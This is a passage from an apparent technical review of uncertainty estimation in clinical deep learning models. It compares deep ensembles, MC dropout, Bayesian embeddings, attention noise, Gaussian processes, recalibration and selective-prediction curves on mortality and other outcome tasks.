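| Negative log-likelihood | 0.209 | 0.004 |
| ECE | 0.016 | 0.004 |

Based on these figures, a developer would have almost no reason to prefer one network to another, yet the choice could change one patient's predicted risk by the 57.5 percentage points mentioned earlier.

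AUROC can hide such large differences because each patient contributes little to it. If 100 patients in a test set die, each accounts for one hundredth of the AUROC. Suppose one network ranks a patient who died above 90% of the survivors, and another ranks the same patient above only 50%. This lowers the second network's AUROC by just 0.004, and a better ranking for another patient can cancel that out.

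The 57.5-point gap is between the highest and lowest of 200 predictions for an extreme case, and such a gap grows with the number of networks. If the predictions follow a bell curve, 200 of them span about 5.5 standard deviations on average, and five span about 2.3. The standard deviation for this patient would then be about 10 points, and a five-member ensemble would typically show a gap of about 24 points, which is still easily enough to affect treatment.

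Averaging all 200 networks raised the AUROC only from 0.862 to 0.864, so the main reason to train so many would be to measure how much their predictions disagree.

### From different risks to different decisions

A hospital might want an alarm that catches 70% of deaths. Dusenberry and colleagues gave each network its own threshold, chosen to reach 70% recall with the fewest possible false alarms. A network flags a patient whose predicted risk is at or above its threshold. If φ is the share of networks that flag the patient, the variance of the decision is φ(1 − φ), which is zero when all the networks make the same decision and highest when they split evenly.

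Separate thresholds matter because some networks may predict higher risks for everyone. Here is a hypothetical patient:

| Network | Predicted risk | Threshold for 70% recall | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 15% | Flag |
| B | 40% | 30% | Flag |
| C | 20% | 25% | Don't flag |

When each network has its own threshold, the decision depends on how that network ranks the patient relative to others, and a general tendency to predict high or low risks cancels out. Networks A and B therefore lead to the same decision even though their predicted risks differ by 20 points. Networks A and C predict the same risk but lead to opposite decisions because C ranks this patient lower than A does.

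Dusenberry and colleagues found that the networks agreed on the decision for one example patient but disagreed sharply about another. They found similar disagreement among 200 networks that predicted diagnoses at discharge, with some patients receiving several different top diagnoses.

The networks can split on a decision even when their predicted risks are similar. If a patient's risk is very close to the threshold, a difference of one percentage point can change the decision. A clinician would probably want to know whether the networks disagree strongly or the patient is a borderline case, and φ alone can't distinguish the two.

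### What the networks learn differently

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) offers one explanation of how equally accurate networks come to disagree. The researchers trained 15 recurrent networks, using five random seeds for each of three types of recurrent unit, on the records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The networks predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within the next 48 hours. They performed about equally well, scoring between 34.6 and 36.6 on a version of AUPRC adjusted for how common the injury is.

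The researchers then changed the test records in ways that should matter little to a patient's kidneys. They shifted the time of day of every entry, and in a further test they also removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Staff usually measure creatinine, the main marker of kidney function, in a routine morning panel, and order extra tests for patients they are watching closely. The timing and choice of tests therefore reflect hospital routine and staff concern. (They aren't entirely separate from physiology, because kidney function does vary over the day.)

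Performance fell, and the gap between the best and worst networks widened. Two LSTMs that differed only in their random seed reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that flipped in one did not flip in the other. All the networks had learned to use hospital routine, but the training data didn't determine how heavily they should rely on it. A network trained without the time of day did equally well on the ordinary test data, so that input was unnecessary.

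An ensemble can reveal this kind of uncertainty only if its members rely on the routine to different degrees. The researchers point out that, even then, choosing a network that passes such tests may work better than averaging it with others that fail them.

### Differences by age and sex

Networks that are equally accurate overall can also differ in their accuracy for particular groups of patients. Dusenberry and colleagues calculated the AUPRC separately for the 3,089 male and 2,548 female patients in their validation set. Across the 200 networks, the AUPRCs for men and women had a correlation of −0.44, so networks that did better for men tended to do worse for women. The AUPRC for the oldest quarter of adults also correlated negatively with those for other age groups (−0.18 to −0.37).

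Dusenberry and colleagues conclude that random variation in training could harm some groups of patients without affecting the overall results. This concern seems reasonable, but we should expect some negative correlation when all the networks have almost the same overall AUPRC, because a gain for one group must then come with a loss for another. The correlation also doesn't show how large the gains and losses are.

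The spread of predictions rose steadily with age and was slightly higher for women than for men. Mortality followed the same pattern, which may explain much of the difference. The same spread in logits produces a wider spread of risks around 20% than around 5%, so older patients could have a wider spread of risks even if the networks had learned just as much about them as about younger patients. Comparing groups at the same mean risk, or on the logit scale, would be fairer.

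Qiu tried to reduce the uncertainty for patients aged 65 or older by adding data. A GRU trained on half of the available patients had an AUROC of 0.73 for this group, compared with 0.81 for younger patients. Adding the older patients who had been left out of the training data raised the AUROC for this group to 0.76. The group's uncertainty score fell from 0.48 to 0.30, but the flaw in the formula makes that fall hard to interpret.

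### One network with Bayesian embeddings

Training 200 networks takes a lot of computation, so Dusenberry and colleagues also tried to get a similar spread of predictions from one. Their networks turn each drug, test or word into a list of numbers called an embedding. The Bayesian version replaces each fixed number in the embedding with a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are learned. For each prediction, the model draws new embeddings from these distributions, while the rest of the network stays the same.

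This network has 7.22 million parameters, compared with 6.16 million for each member of the ensemble. An ensemble of 200 members has 1.23 billion in total, about 170 times as many as this network, and even one of five has 30.8 million. Using the single network reduces training and storage, but 200 draws still take 200 runs at prediction time.

Dusenberry and colleagues also tried making other parts of the network Bayesian. These are the results on the MIMIC-III test set, averaging 200 predictions per patient:

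| Weights that vary | AUPRC | AUROC | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, in an ensemble of 200 networks | 0.392 | 0.864 | 0.205 |
| Embeddings | 0.398 | 0.861 | 0.206 |
| Output layer | 0.370 | 0.857 | 0.225 |
| Hidden and output layers | 0.389 | 0.861 | 0.210 |
| LSTM, hidden and output layers | 0.386 | 0.854 | 0.215 |
| All, in one Bayesian network | 0.383 | 0.855 | 0.210 |

The network with Bayesian embeddings predicted about as well as the ensemble. On eICU, its AUROC was lower (0.773 against 0.787) but its AUPRC was slightly higher (0.224 against 0.220). The last two networks in the table, which also vary the LSTM's own weights, did worse. Varying those weights could be harmful, as hourly dropout masks are, but the difference could just as easily come from size, because the automated search gave these two networks LSTMs of only 16 units instead of 1,024.

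It is less clear that Bayesian embeddings give the right spread of predictions. Dusenberry and colleagues compared predictions from a model with Bayesian embeddings to the ensemble's for four patients and judged them similar by eye. That is too few patients to show that one network can replace the ensemble, especially since Fort and colleagues found that variants of a single image classifier disagreed much less than separately trained ones.

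Bayesian embeddings learned narrow distributions for common words in the clinical notes, such as "the" and "and", and wide ones for rare words, such as "anesthesiologist". Epistemic uncertainty should be higher for rare words. Ordinary MC dropout lacks this property because its fixed dropout rate drops common and rare words equally often.

Dusenberry and colleagues mention MC dropout but didn't test it, so their study doesn't show whether predictions would vary across dropout passes for the same patients as they did across the 200 networks.

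### Low variance without better prediction

In *Dynamic predictions of postoperative complications*, Shickel, Loftus and colleagues (2023) used MC dropout on many more patient records than the early studies did. They trained networks to predict nine complications, using data from 47,188 operations at the University of Florida, and tested them on 20,293 later ones. For each patient they ran 100 dropout passes and used the variance of the predicted risks as the uncertainty score.

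Only part of their system is recurrent. The preoperative model is an ordinary network with 402 inputs, such as diagnoses, planned procedure and earlier test results. The intraoperative model is a GRU that processes minute-by-minute measurements from the operation, forwards and backwards, with an attention layer that weights the minutes. The postoperative model combines the two. The table gives results for two complications, using separate models trained on each one. The typical standard deviation is the square root of the average variance.

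| Complication | Model | Typical standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care for over 48 hours | Preoperative | 5.9 points | 0.887 |
| | Intraoperative | 3.4 points | 0.887 |
| | Postoperative | 6.1 points | 0.919 |
| Wound complications | Preoperative | 5.5 points | 0.761 |
| | Intraoperative | 2.4 points | 0.608 |
| | Postoperative | 5.4 points | 0.777 |

For prolonged intensive care, the postoperative model had the best AUROC and the widest spread. For wound complications, the intraoperative model had by far the narrowest spread and by far the worst AUROC. A narrower spread therefore does not indicate that one model predicts better than another. This comparison between models does not show whether a given model makes more errors on the patients with the widest spread.

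Shickel and colleagues suggest that the intraoperative model varies less because its inputs are mostly physiology, while many preoperative inputs reflect clinicians' decisions. A simpler explanation is that measurements during surgery predict wound complications poorly. Weakly informative inputs contribute little to the logit, so dropping their contributions changes it little. In the extreme case, a network that gave every patient the same risk would have zero variance and an AUROC of 0.5.

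The network's design affects the variance too. Shickel and colleagues also trained versions that predicted all nine complications at once, and these had a higher variance in 26 of 27 comparisons, usually with almost the same AUROC. For prolonged intensive care, the average variance of the preoperative model rose by 70%, while its AUROC fell from 0.887 to 0.883. The article's main text omits the dropout rate and which layers used dropout, although both directly affect the variance.

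The training method also changes what the variance measures. Shickel and colleagues gave rare outcomes more weight, in inverse proportion to their frequency. If the weights fully balance the outcomes, a patient with the average risk of death, 1.7%, gets a score near 50%, where a given spread in the logits produces the largest spread in the scores. Unless someone converts the scores back to real probabilities, a standard deviation of five percentage points doesn't mean that the patient's risk of a complication is uncertain by five percentage points.

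## Uncertainty in attention-based models and transformers

Shickel and colleagues used an attention layer so that some minutes of an operation could affect the predicted risk more than others. Attention adds a source of uncertainty to the model, because the weight each event receives is an estimate.

### RETAIN: weights for visits and features

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, designed a recurrent network that weights a patient's visits as well as the features within each visit. For a patient with T visits, let x_j be a list of zeros and ones showing which medical codes staff recorded at visit j. The network computes the risk in five steps:

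1. Turn each visit into a vector, v_j = W_emb x_j.
2. Run a recurrent network over the visits from last to first, giving a hidden state g_j for each. Compute the score e_j = w_α · g_j + b_α and the visit weight α_j = exp(e_j) / Σ_k exp(e_k). The visit weights are positive and add up to one.
3. Run a second recurrent network in the same direction, giving hidden states h_j. Compute the feature weights β_j = tanh(W_β h_j + b_β), which lie between −1 and 1.
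4. Add up the weighted visits, c = Σ_j α_j β_j ∘ v_j.
5. Compute the predicted risk, sigmoid(w · c + b).

The last two steps contain only sums and products before the sigmoid, so the logit splits into one contribution per code. Code k at visit j contributes α_j w · (β_j ∘ W_k), where W_k is column k of W_emb. A clinician can use this to see how much an old diagnosis added to the risk. However, the calculation holds α_j and β_j fixed, even though they also depend on the codes.

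Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on 18 months of records from 3,884 patients with heart failure and 28,903 without it. Attention made the predictions easier to interpret but no more accurate than those of an ordinary two-layer GRU. Both models had an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.790 for logistic regression.

RETAIN gives one predicted risk per patient. Choi and colleagues trained it with 60% dropout on both the visit vectors and c, so anyone could turn it into an MC dropout model. The earlier variance formula holds exactly for dropout on c, because the logit is a weighted sum of the entries of c. At 60%, the standard deviation of the logit is about 2.4 times what it would be at 20% with the same weights. Choi and colleagues chose the rate by searching for good predictions, without considering the spread it would produce.

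### Making the attention scores random

Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction*, replaced RETAIN's fixed attention scores with draws from normal distributions. For the visit scores,

e_j ~ N(μ_j, σ_j²), with μ_j = w_α · g_j + b_α and log σ_j² = u_α · g_j + s_α

Here u_α and s_α are extra learned weights. The model computes the scores behind β_j in the same way. Both μ_j and σ_j depend on the hidden state g_j, and therefore on the patient's record, so the network can learn to add more noise for some patients and events than for others.

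An older kind of random attention includes each event with probability μ and ignores it otherwise. The variance of the event's weight is then μ(1 − μ), so the weight is always highly uncertain when μ is near 0.5. With a normal distribution, the variance can be set separately from the mean.

Heo and colleagues also applied MC dropout to the two recurrent networks. Each pass draws a dropout mask, runs the recurrent networks, draws the attention scores from the resulting distributions and computes a risk. Heo and colleagues interpret the variation from the masks as epistemic uncertainty and the variation from the attention noise as uncertainty in the individual patient's data.

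Suppose three visits would contribute −1, 1 and 2 to the logit if each had all the attention weight, and the constant b is −2. The first two visits have attention scores of 0 and 1. The latest visit's score has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Score of latest visit | Visit weights | Logit | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16%, 42%, 42% | −0.89 | 29% |
| 2 | 9%, 24%, 67% | −0.51 | 37% |
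| 3 | 4%, 11%, 84% | −0.24 | 44% |

About two thirds of the draws would give a risk between 29% and 44%. But if all three visits contributed 2, the logit would be 0 for every draw, because the weights always add up to one. Noise in the visit weights therefore spreads the predictions only when the visits imply different risks. It produces no spread for a patient with a single visit, despite that patient having the shortest history, though noise in the feature weights still can.

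The size of the attention noise depends on the strength of the weight decay as well as on the data. Heo and colleagues' training objective has no separate penalty on the noise, because they set the approximate distribution of the attention scores equal to the model's own, which makes that KL term zero. Random variation in the logit raises the average loss, by Jensen's inequality, so training should tend to shrink the noise wherever it affects predictions. Weight decay instead pulls log σ² towards zero, which means a variance of one.

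### Which gains come from the attention noise

Heo and colleagues compared several versions on mortality prediction using 4,000 stays from PhysioNet 2012. They averaged the results over five random splits, each with 400 test patients. Their expected calibration error (ECE) compares the model's confidence in the more likely outcome with how often that outcome occurs, in percentage points.

| Attention | AUROC | ECE |
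|---|---|---|
| Fixed, as in RETAIN | 0.765 | 7.23 |
| On-off | 0.764 | 7.70 |
| Normal, same variance for all patients | 0.776 | 5.03 |
| Normal, variance depends on patient | 0.783 | 4.22 |

The difference between the first and last rows can't all be attributed to attention noise, because the fixed version made one prediction per patient with dropout turned off, while both normal versions averaged predictions over dropout masks. Most of the improvement, 2.2 of the 3.0 points of ECE and 0.011 of the 0.018 in AUROC, came between the fixed version and the version with the same variance for everyone. Averaging over masks might have produced much of that by itself, and testing a RETAIN model with MC dropout would have shown whether it did.

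The last two rows are a fairer comparison because both versions use dropout in the same way. Letting the variance depend on the patient lowered the ECE by another 0.8 points, and also lowered it on all five other tasks, including sepsis and pancreatic cancer. This is decent evidence that patient-specific noise helps calibration. The evidence that it improves AUROC is weaker, since the reported margins of error were about 0.02 and the AUROC for sepsis didn't improve.

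In a test where the models could withhold predictions, Heo and colleagues this time applied MC dropout to RETAIN. They ran each model 30 times per patient and withheld the prediction if the standard deviation across runs exceeded a threshold. At the same share of correct predictions, the models with attention noise made fewer wrong ones than RETAIN with MC dropout. Dropout alone can't explain this advantage. It could still come from more accurate predictions rather than a better ranking of patients by uncertainty, because a more accurate model makes fewer errors at any threshold.

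The variance might also be useful in itself. For one patient, it was low for the weights on the start of mechanical ventilation and on a fall in the Glasgow coma score from 15 to 10. It was high for the weight on urine output, whose previous value was missing. One example is not enough to tell how often the variances make such good sense.

### From record entries to tokens

Transformers use attention between events instead of a recurrent network. They process a record as a sequence of tokens, the units that a language model uses for words or parts of words. In *BEHRT*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) treat each diagnosis as a word, each visit as a sentence and the patient's whole history as a document. They trained the model on nearly 1.6 million people to predict 301 conditions, and its average precision was 8 to 11 percentage points higher than that of earlier networks.

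A later version of BEHRT that also includes drugs represents each token as the sum of four embeddings: one for the diagnosis or drug, one for the patient's age at the time, one for the position in the sequence of visits, and one that helps separate neighbouring visits. A diagnosis of diabetes at 45 therefore has a different input vector from the same diagnosis at 70. Tipirneni and Reddy's triplets include the exact time and the measured value, which matter more in intensive care, where a patient's prognosis can change within an hour.

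Each layer has two parts. The attention part adds Σ_j A_ij V_j to token i's vector, where A_ij is the weight of token j in token i's update and V_j is a transformed version of token j's vector. The feed-forward part passes each token's vector through a small network and adds the result to that vector. After the last layer, the model passes one summary vector for the patient to an output head, a small network that computes the risk. All the layers before the head are called the body.

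### Where dropout can act

| Place | What a pass removes |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | Random entries of each token's starting vector |
| Attention weights | Random links between pairs of tokens |
| Feed-forward layers | Random hidden units |
| Output head | Random entries of the summary vector or hidden units in the head |

Dropout in the body of a transformer destroys less information than sampling a new dropout mask at every hourly step of a recurrent network. Each transformer layer adds to a token's vector instead of overwriting it, so dropping a unit in one layer doesn't erase what earlier layers stored.

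Dropping attention weights creates a spread in the output that depends on the length of the record. Suppose a token attends equally to n others, all with the same value. With a dropout rate of 10%, the standard deviation of the output is 15% of that value for 5 tokens but only 1.5% for 500. It is reasonable for a short record to give a less certain prediction, but patients with long records may get a narrow spread from this source even if their disease is rare in the training data.

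The Bayesian argument for MC dropout also fits transformers poorly because it requires each pass to use a single setting of the weights. Ordinary dropout draws a new mask for every token, so one pass applies different feed-forward weights to tokens that should share them. Dropout on attention weights is another problem. The model calculates these weights from each record, so removing one doesn't correspond to any setting of the learned weights. The spread of predictions across passes could still be useful, but Gal and Ghahramani's derivation doesn't justify it.

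If dropout acts only in the head, the body needs to run only once per patient. A hundred passes then take little more compute than one, which helps when the body has hundreds of millions of weights. The drawback is that every pass starts from the same summary of the patient, as in Qiu's GRU.

### BEHRT with a Gaussian process

Li, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Bayesian Gaussian processes for uncertainty estimation in electronic health records*, replaced BEHRT's output head with a Gaussian process. This method predicts a patient's outcome from those of similar training patients, where a function called the kernel measures similarity. In the simplest case, n training patients have identical summary vectors and the new patient's similarity to them is s, between 0 and 1. For a measured outcome with noise variance σ², and a prior variance of one, the uncertainty about the new patient's expected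 outcome is

Variance = 1 − s² n/(n + σ²)

With σ² = 1 and a perfect match, the variance is 0.5 with one training patient and 0.01 with a hundred. If the similarity is 0.1, the variance is still 0.99 with a hundred. Yes-or-no outcomes require an approximation, but the principle is the same. A Gaussian process's uncertainty therefore falls as similar patients accumulate and stays high for patients unlike any in the training data, neither of which MC dropout with a fixed rate guarantees.

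The computation for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of patients and would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ steps for Li and colleagues' smallest dataset. They used an approximation that summarises the training patients with a grid of stand-in points, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of patients.

Relying on similarity between summary vectors is also a weakness. If the body gives an unusual patient the same summary as a common type of patient, the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimate will be low. Li and colleagues point out that a Gaussian process on a fixed body also leaves out uncertainty in the body itself. They therefore combined it with random embeddings, drawn from learned normal distributions much like those of Dusenberry and colleagues. Each draw gives the patient a slightly different summary, and the Gaussian process adds its own uncertainty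 to each. The attention and feed-forward layers between the embeddings and the Gaussian process stay fixed.

The data came from the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which collects general practice records from across the UK. The model predicted a first diagnosis of one of three diseases within six months.

| Disease | Patients | Share with the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 788,880 | 8.3% |
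| Diabetes | 913,799 | 11.3% |
| Depression | 1,453,012 | 16% |

These shares aren't six-month rates. For patients who developed the disease, the researchers used the records up to the diagnosis, however many years that took. They cut the other patients' records at a random point. A model trained on this mix will probably overstate the six-month risk of ordinary patients, so its risk estimates and their standard deviations would need adjusting before use.

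In a 2020 preprint, Li, Rao and colleagues compared six versions: random embeddings, a random output head, both together, two kinds of Gaussian process on a fixed body, and the full combination. The full combination signalled insufficient data and identified wrong predictions better than the simpler methods, and it predicted about as well overall. It was also less prone to overconfidence, especially about the minority of patients who got the disease.

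These results support making more than one part of the model random, but they don't show that a Gaussian process works better than ordinary dropout or a deep ensemble, because none of the six versions used either. Li and colleagues call their criteria for judging uncertainty qualitative. They also note that the mean and standard deviation of a patient's predictions are highly correlated, so the mean risk may account for some of the success at finding errors.

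They had a good reason not to rely on log-likelihood. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, several approximations underestimated the variance relative to nearly exact Bayesian inference but achieved similar log-likelihoods on test data. A good log-likelihood is therefore better evidence that the mean prediction is accurate than that the spread is.

### Small ensembles on a large model

Training a full ensemble takes a lot of compute when each member is a large model trained on millions of records for reuse across many tasks. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Clinical Outcome Predictions with (Large) Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore left the pretrained model unchanged and applied Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles to the heads, the small networks that make predictions from its output. The pretrained model, CLMBR-T-base, has 12 transformer layers and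 was trained on 2.57 million Stanford patient records to predict the next medical code. It turns each patient's history into 768 numbers, which a two-layer head uses to predict the outcome.

They trained heads for ten tasks on EHRSHOT, a dataset of 6,739 Stanford patients. The ensemble had five heads with different seeds and settings, and MC dropout used a rate of 50%. They also tried multi-task heads, which receive a vector identifying the task and learn several related tasks together. These are the negative log-likelihoods for six of the tasks:

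| Task | One head | MC dropout | Five heads | Five multi-task heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay over seven days | 1.53 | 1.37 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Low platelets | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Anaemia | 1.79 | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| New hypertension | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| New heart attack | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

An ensemble of five single-task heads had a lower negative log-likelihood than a single head on all ten tasks. MC dropout improved on the single head on eight, usually by a smaller margin. However, the single head performed poorly to begin with, and on four tasks even the ensemble did worse than predicting 50% for every patient, which gives a negative log-likelihood of 0.693. Averaging the heads reduced their severe overconfidence, but the resulting predictions were still not good.

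The large improvement for low platelets has a different explanation. The single head scored almost exactly what a constant prediction of 50% would, which suggests that its training failed. Averaging five such heads would still give 50%, so at least some of the ensemble's heads must have trained successfully. The same happened with high potassium. A single multi-task head, without an ensemble, also avoided the failure on both tasks.

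In Chen and colleagues' study, multi-task training improved the ensemble's negative log-likelihood on all five laboratory tasks and worsened it on the other five, which had far fewer labelled examples. These results don't support the study's conclusion that multi-task ensembles are consistently better than single-task ones.

They also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two general language models that are now several generations old, to answer yes or no from a written description of each patient. They asked each model the same question five times and used the entropy of the answers as the uncertainty score. For GPT-4 alone, the AUROC of this score for recognising correct answers ranged from 0.34 to 0.69, with most values near 0.5, the level of random guessing. Pooling the two models' answers raised the AUROC on nine of the ten tasks, to as much as 0.85. Asking a different model seems to be a better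 way to tell whether an answer is correct than repeating the question to one model, although each task had only 100 test records.

By contrast, "reducing uncertainty" for the heads on CLMBR-T-base means improving the calibration and loss of their averaged risk predictions. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the heads' predictions differ more for patients whose outcomes they get wrong.

### CURA and the problem of inflated risks

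In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used language models to read clinical notes. They trained each model further on notes from MIMIC-IV, froze it, and trained a set of 32 small heads on its summary vectors. Their MC dropout baseline made 10 passes through the heads with a dropout rate of 50%, and their ensemble baseline had five such sets of heads. Because the language model was frozen, extra passes through the heads would have needed almost no computation, so there was little reason to stop at 10.

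CURA keeps a single set of heads but adds two terms to the loss. The first penalises low entropy on wrong predictions and high entropy on correct ones. The second pulls each patient's mean risk towards the outcome rate among the most similar training patients, for example the 200 with the closest summary vectors.

The notes were discharge summaries, which clinicians write after the stay, so three of the five tasks, including death in hospital, concerned events that had already happened. The other two, death within 7 or 30 days of discharge, are real forecasts. The table below gives their negative log-likelihoods with BioGPT, one of the three language models. The last row gives the score for a constant prediction equal to the overall death rate, calculated from the rates of 0.88% at 7 days and 2.87% at 30 days.

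| Method | 7-day mortality | 30-day mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary heads | 0.120 | 0.231 |
| MC dropout | 0.127 | 0.230 |
| Ensemble of heads | 0.110 | 0.215 |
| CURA | 0.075 | 0.146 |
| Same risk for everyone | 0.050 | 0.130 |

Every method did worse than giving all patients the same risk, even though the models ranked patients well, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.89. This is probably because Wang and colleagues, like Shickel and colleagues, gave rare outcomes extra weight in training, which pushes predicted risks far above the true rates. Ensembles and MC dropout can't correct this, because an average of inflated risks is still inflated. A simple adjustment of the risks after training might remove much of CURA's advantage, but the baselines didn't include one.

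Across three language models and five tasks, the ensemble of heads had a better negative log-likelihood than ordinary heads in 14 of 15 cases and tied in the other, though the gains were small. MC dropout was better than ordinary heads in five cases, tied in two and worse in eight.

Like Chen and colleagues, Wang and colleagues did not test disagreement between the heads. Their uncertainty score is the entropy of the mean risk divided by the maximum possible entropy. They report, for example, the share of patients with the outcome who fell into a "safe" region, where both the score and the predicted risk were below 0.1. A score below 0.1 requires a mean risk below about 1.3% or above about 98.7%, so the safe region contains everyone with a predicted risk below about 1.3%. CURA had the lowest share on all five tasks except death in hospital, but this result depends only on the predicted risks.

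### Why heads on one body share its blind spots

Applying dropout to the heads or retraining them can't recover information that is missing from the body's output vectors. If a patient takes a new drug for which the body has no embedding, or had a transplant too long ago to be included in the body's input, all the heads predict as if the drug or transplant didn't exist, and their predictions may be very close. CURA's comparison with similar patients has the same weakness because it uses the same vectors to find them.

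The variance of a patient's predicted risk, r, over retraining of the whole model splits into two parts:

Var(r) = average over bodies of Var(r | body) + variance over bodies of E(r | body)

Heads on a single frozen body capture only the variation among heads on that body, not the variation between bodies. Suppose that three equally good bodies lead to average risks of 10%, 30% and 50% for a patient, and that the heads on each body have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A hospital using any one of these bodies would estimate a standard deviation of 2 points, although the standard deviation over all three bodies is about 16 points.

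How large the second part is for real clinical models remains unclear, because neither Chen and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compared heads on several bodies. Measuring it fully would mean pre-training the body several times. Training five copies of one pre-trained body further on the hospital's own data takes much less computation and lets the summaries vary. But the copies would all start from the same weights, and Fort and colleagues identified different starting weights as the main source of variety. The ensemble would therefore probably still understate how much a different body could change the prediction.

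## Are the estimates calibrated, and do they find the model's errors?

MC dropout and deep ensembles both produce a mean risk and an uncertainty score. The mean risk should be calibrated, and the uncertainty score should be higher for bad predictions than for good ones. Both are easiest to check on test patients from the same source as the training patients.

A method can be well calibrated without finding the model's errors, or find them despite poor calibration. A model that gives everyone the overall death rate is perfectly calibrated, but its uncertainty score is the same for every patient. The reverse happened in *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*. The MC dropout network had a higher ECE (0.076) than all four simpler models, yet its error rate roughly doubled from the least uncertain third of cases to the most uncertain.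 According to *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), which uses microscope images, averaging members' predictions pulls probabilities towards the middle. This may worsen the ECE, but it also dampens the confident mistakes of single members, which may improve how well the uncertainty scores rank cases.

What counts as a bad prediction also depends on whether the model gives a label or a risk. If it labels each patient with the likelier outcome, the label is wrong whenever the other outcome occurs. A risk estimate is bad if it is far from the patient's true risk, which nobody can observe. The death of a patient with a predicted risk of 30% is not evidence that the estimate was bad. Meijerink and colleagues note that someone who needs a label wants to avoid every kind of uncertainty, while someone who needs a risk can accept aleatoric uncertainty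 and only wants to know whether to trust the estimate. Most experiments count wrong labels or measure AUROC, so their results are much more informative about labels than about risk estimates.

### Calibration, and what recalibrating one network achieves

Developers can correct a single network's risks after training, so MC dropout and deep ensembles should have to beat a recalibrated network. Two simple corrections adjust the logit, a, before the sigmoid turns it into a risk:

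Platt scaling: a′ = αa + β

Temperature scaling: a′ = a/T

Developers choose α and β, or T, to fit the outcomes of patients held out from training. A temperature T above 1 moves every risk towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) cites earlier work that found temperature scaling simple, fast and often highly effective.

Class weighting, which gives deaths extra weight in training, makes predicted risks too high, and temperature scaling can't correct this. On the 48-hour mortality task, 13.23% of patients die. Weights that fully balance the outcomes multiply the predicted odds of death by 86.77/13.23, or about 6.6. A patient with a true risk of 5% then gets a predicted risk of 26%, and one with a true risk of 13% gets 50%. Temperature scaling leaves the 50% prediction unchanged at any temperature. Averaging over dropout passes or ensemble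 members doesn't correct either prediction, but Platt scaling can correct both by subtracting log 6.6, or 1.9, from the logit.

*Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a network that predicted death in intensive care from MIMIC-IV records. Balanced training made its predicted risks far too high, but Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.17–0.19 to 0.010–0.015 on three MIMIC-IV test sets. Meijerink and colleagues also used Platt scaling after class weighting, and reached an ECE of about 0.02.

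MC dropout and ensembles help much less when the single network is already reasonably calibrated. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* compared them on 6,215 MIMIC-IV patients, 1,242 of them in the test set. An LSTM processed the patient record, an image network processed a chest X-ray, and a final layer combined their outputs. The table gives the ECE in percentage points.

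| Outcome | One network | One network with temperature scaling | MC dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 3-month mortality | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 6-month mortality | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 1-year mortality | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

No method is consistently best. Many standard errors are several tenths of a point, and for each outcome the four methods' Brier scores are within 0.001 of each other. Temperature scaling didn't reliably help. There was little overconfidence to correct, and the validation set had only 488 patients, which may be too few to estimate the temperature well.

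MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, found much the same for patients who had radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. The inputs were mostly images (CT scans, PET scans and radiation dose maps), along with clinical features. The models predicted difficulty swallowing and dry mouth after six months, and survival and tumour control after two years. The table shows AUROC, with calibration error in brackets, measured using a version of ECE with at least 25 patients in each bin.

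| Outcome | Test patients | One network | MC dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | 241 | 0.88 (0.08) | 0.86 (0.07) | 0.87 (0.12) |
| Dry mouth | 241 | 0.72 (0.15) | 0.71 (0.18) | 0.72 (0.18) |
| Survival | 85 | 0.71 (0.13) | 0.74 (0.10) | 0.73 (0.12) |
| Tumour control | 85 | 0.58 (0.16) | 0.62 (0.21) | 0.57 (0.18) |

MC dropout or the ensemble had a lower calibration error than the single network in only three of eight comparisons, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Averaging predictions probably improves calibration most when the single network is badly overconfident and nobody has corrected that overconfidence, as with the heads that Chen and colleagues trained on a frozen transformer.

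Developers can also recalibrate an ensemble by fitting a separate temperature for each member or one temperature for the whole ensemble, as *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes. The average of calibrated members can still be poorly calibrated, as in the earlier example with age and kidney function, so it is safer to check and correct the mean risk after averaging.

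### Selective-prediction curves

A selective-prediction curve tests the uncertainty score. To draw one:

1. Compute the score for every test patient and sort the patients by it.
2. Remove the most uncertain patients, for example the top 10%.
3. Measure performance on the rest, such as the error rate or AUROC.
4. Repeat for other percentages, and plot performance against the share of patients kept, called the coverage.

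If the score finds errors, performance should improve as coverage falls. Researchers often summarise the curve by its average height. When the curve plots the error rate, they call this number the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. ("Risk" here means the model's error rate, not a patient's predicted risk.)

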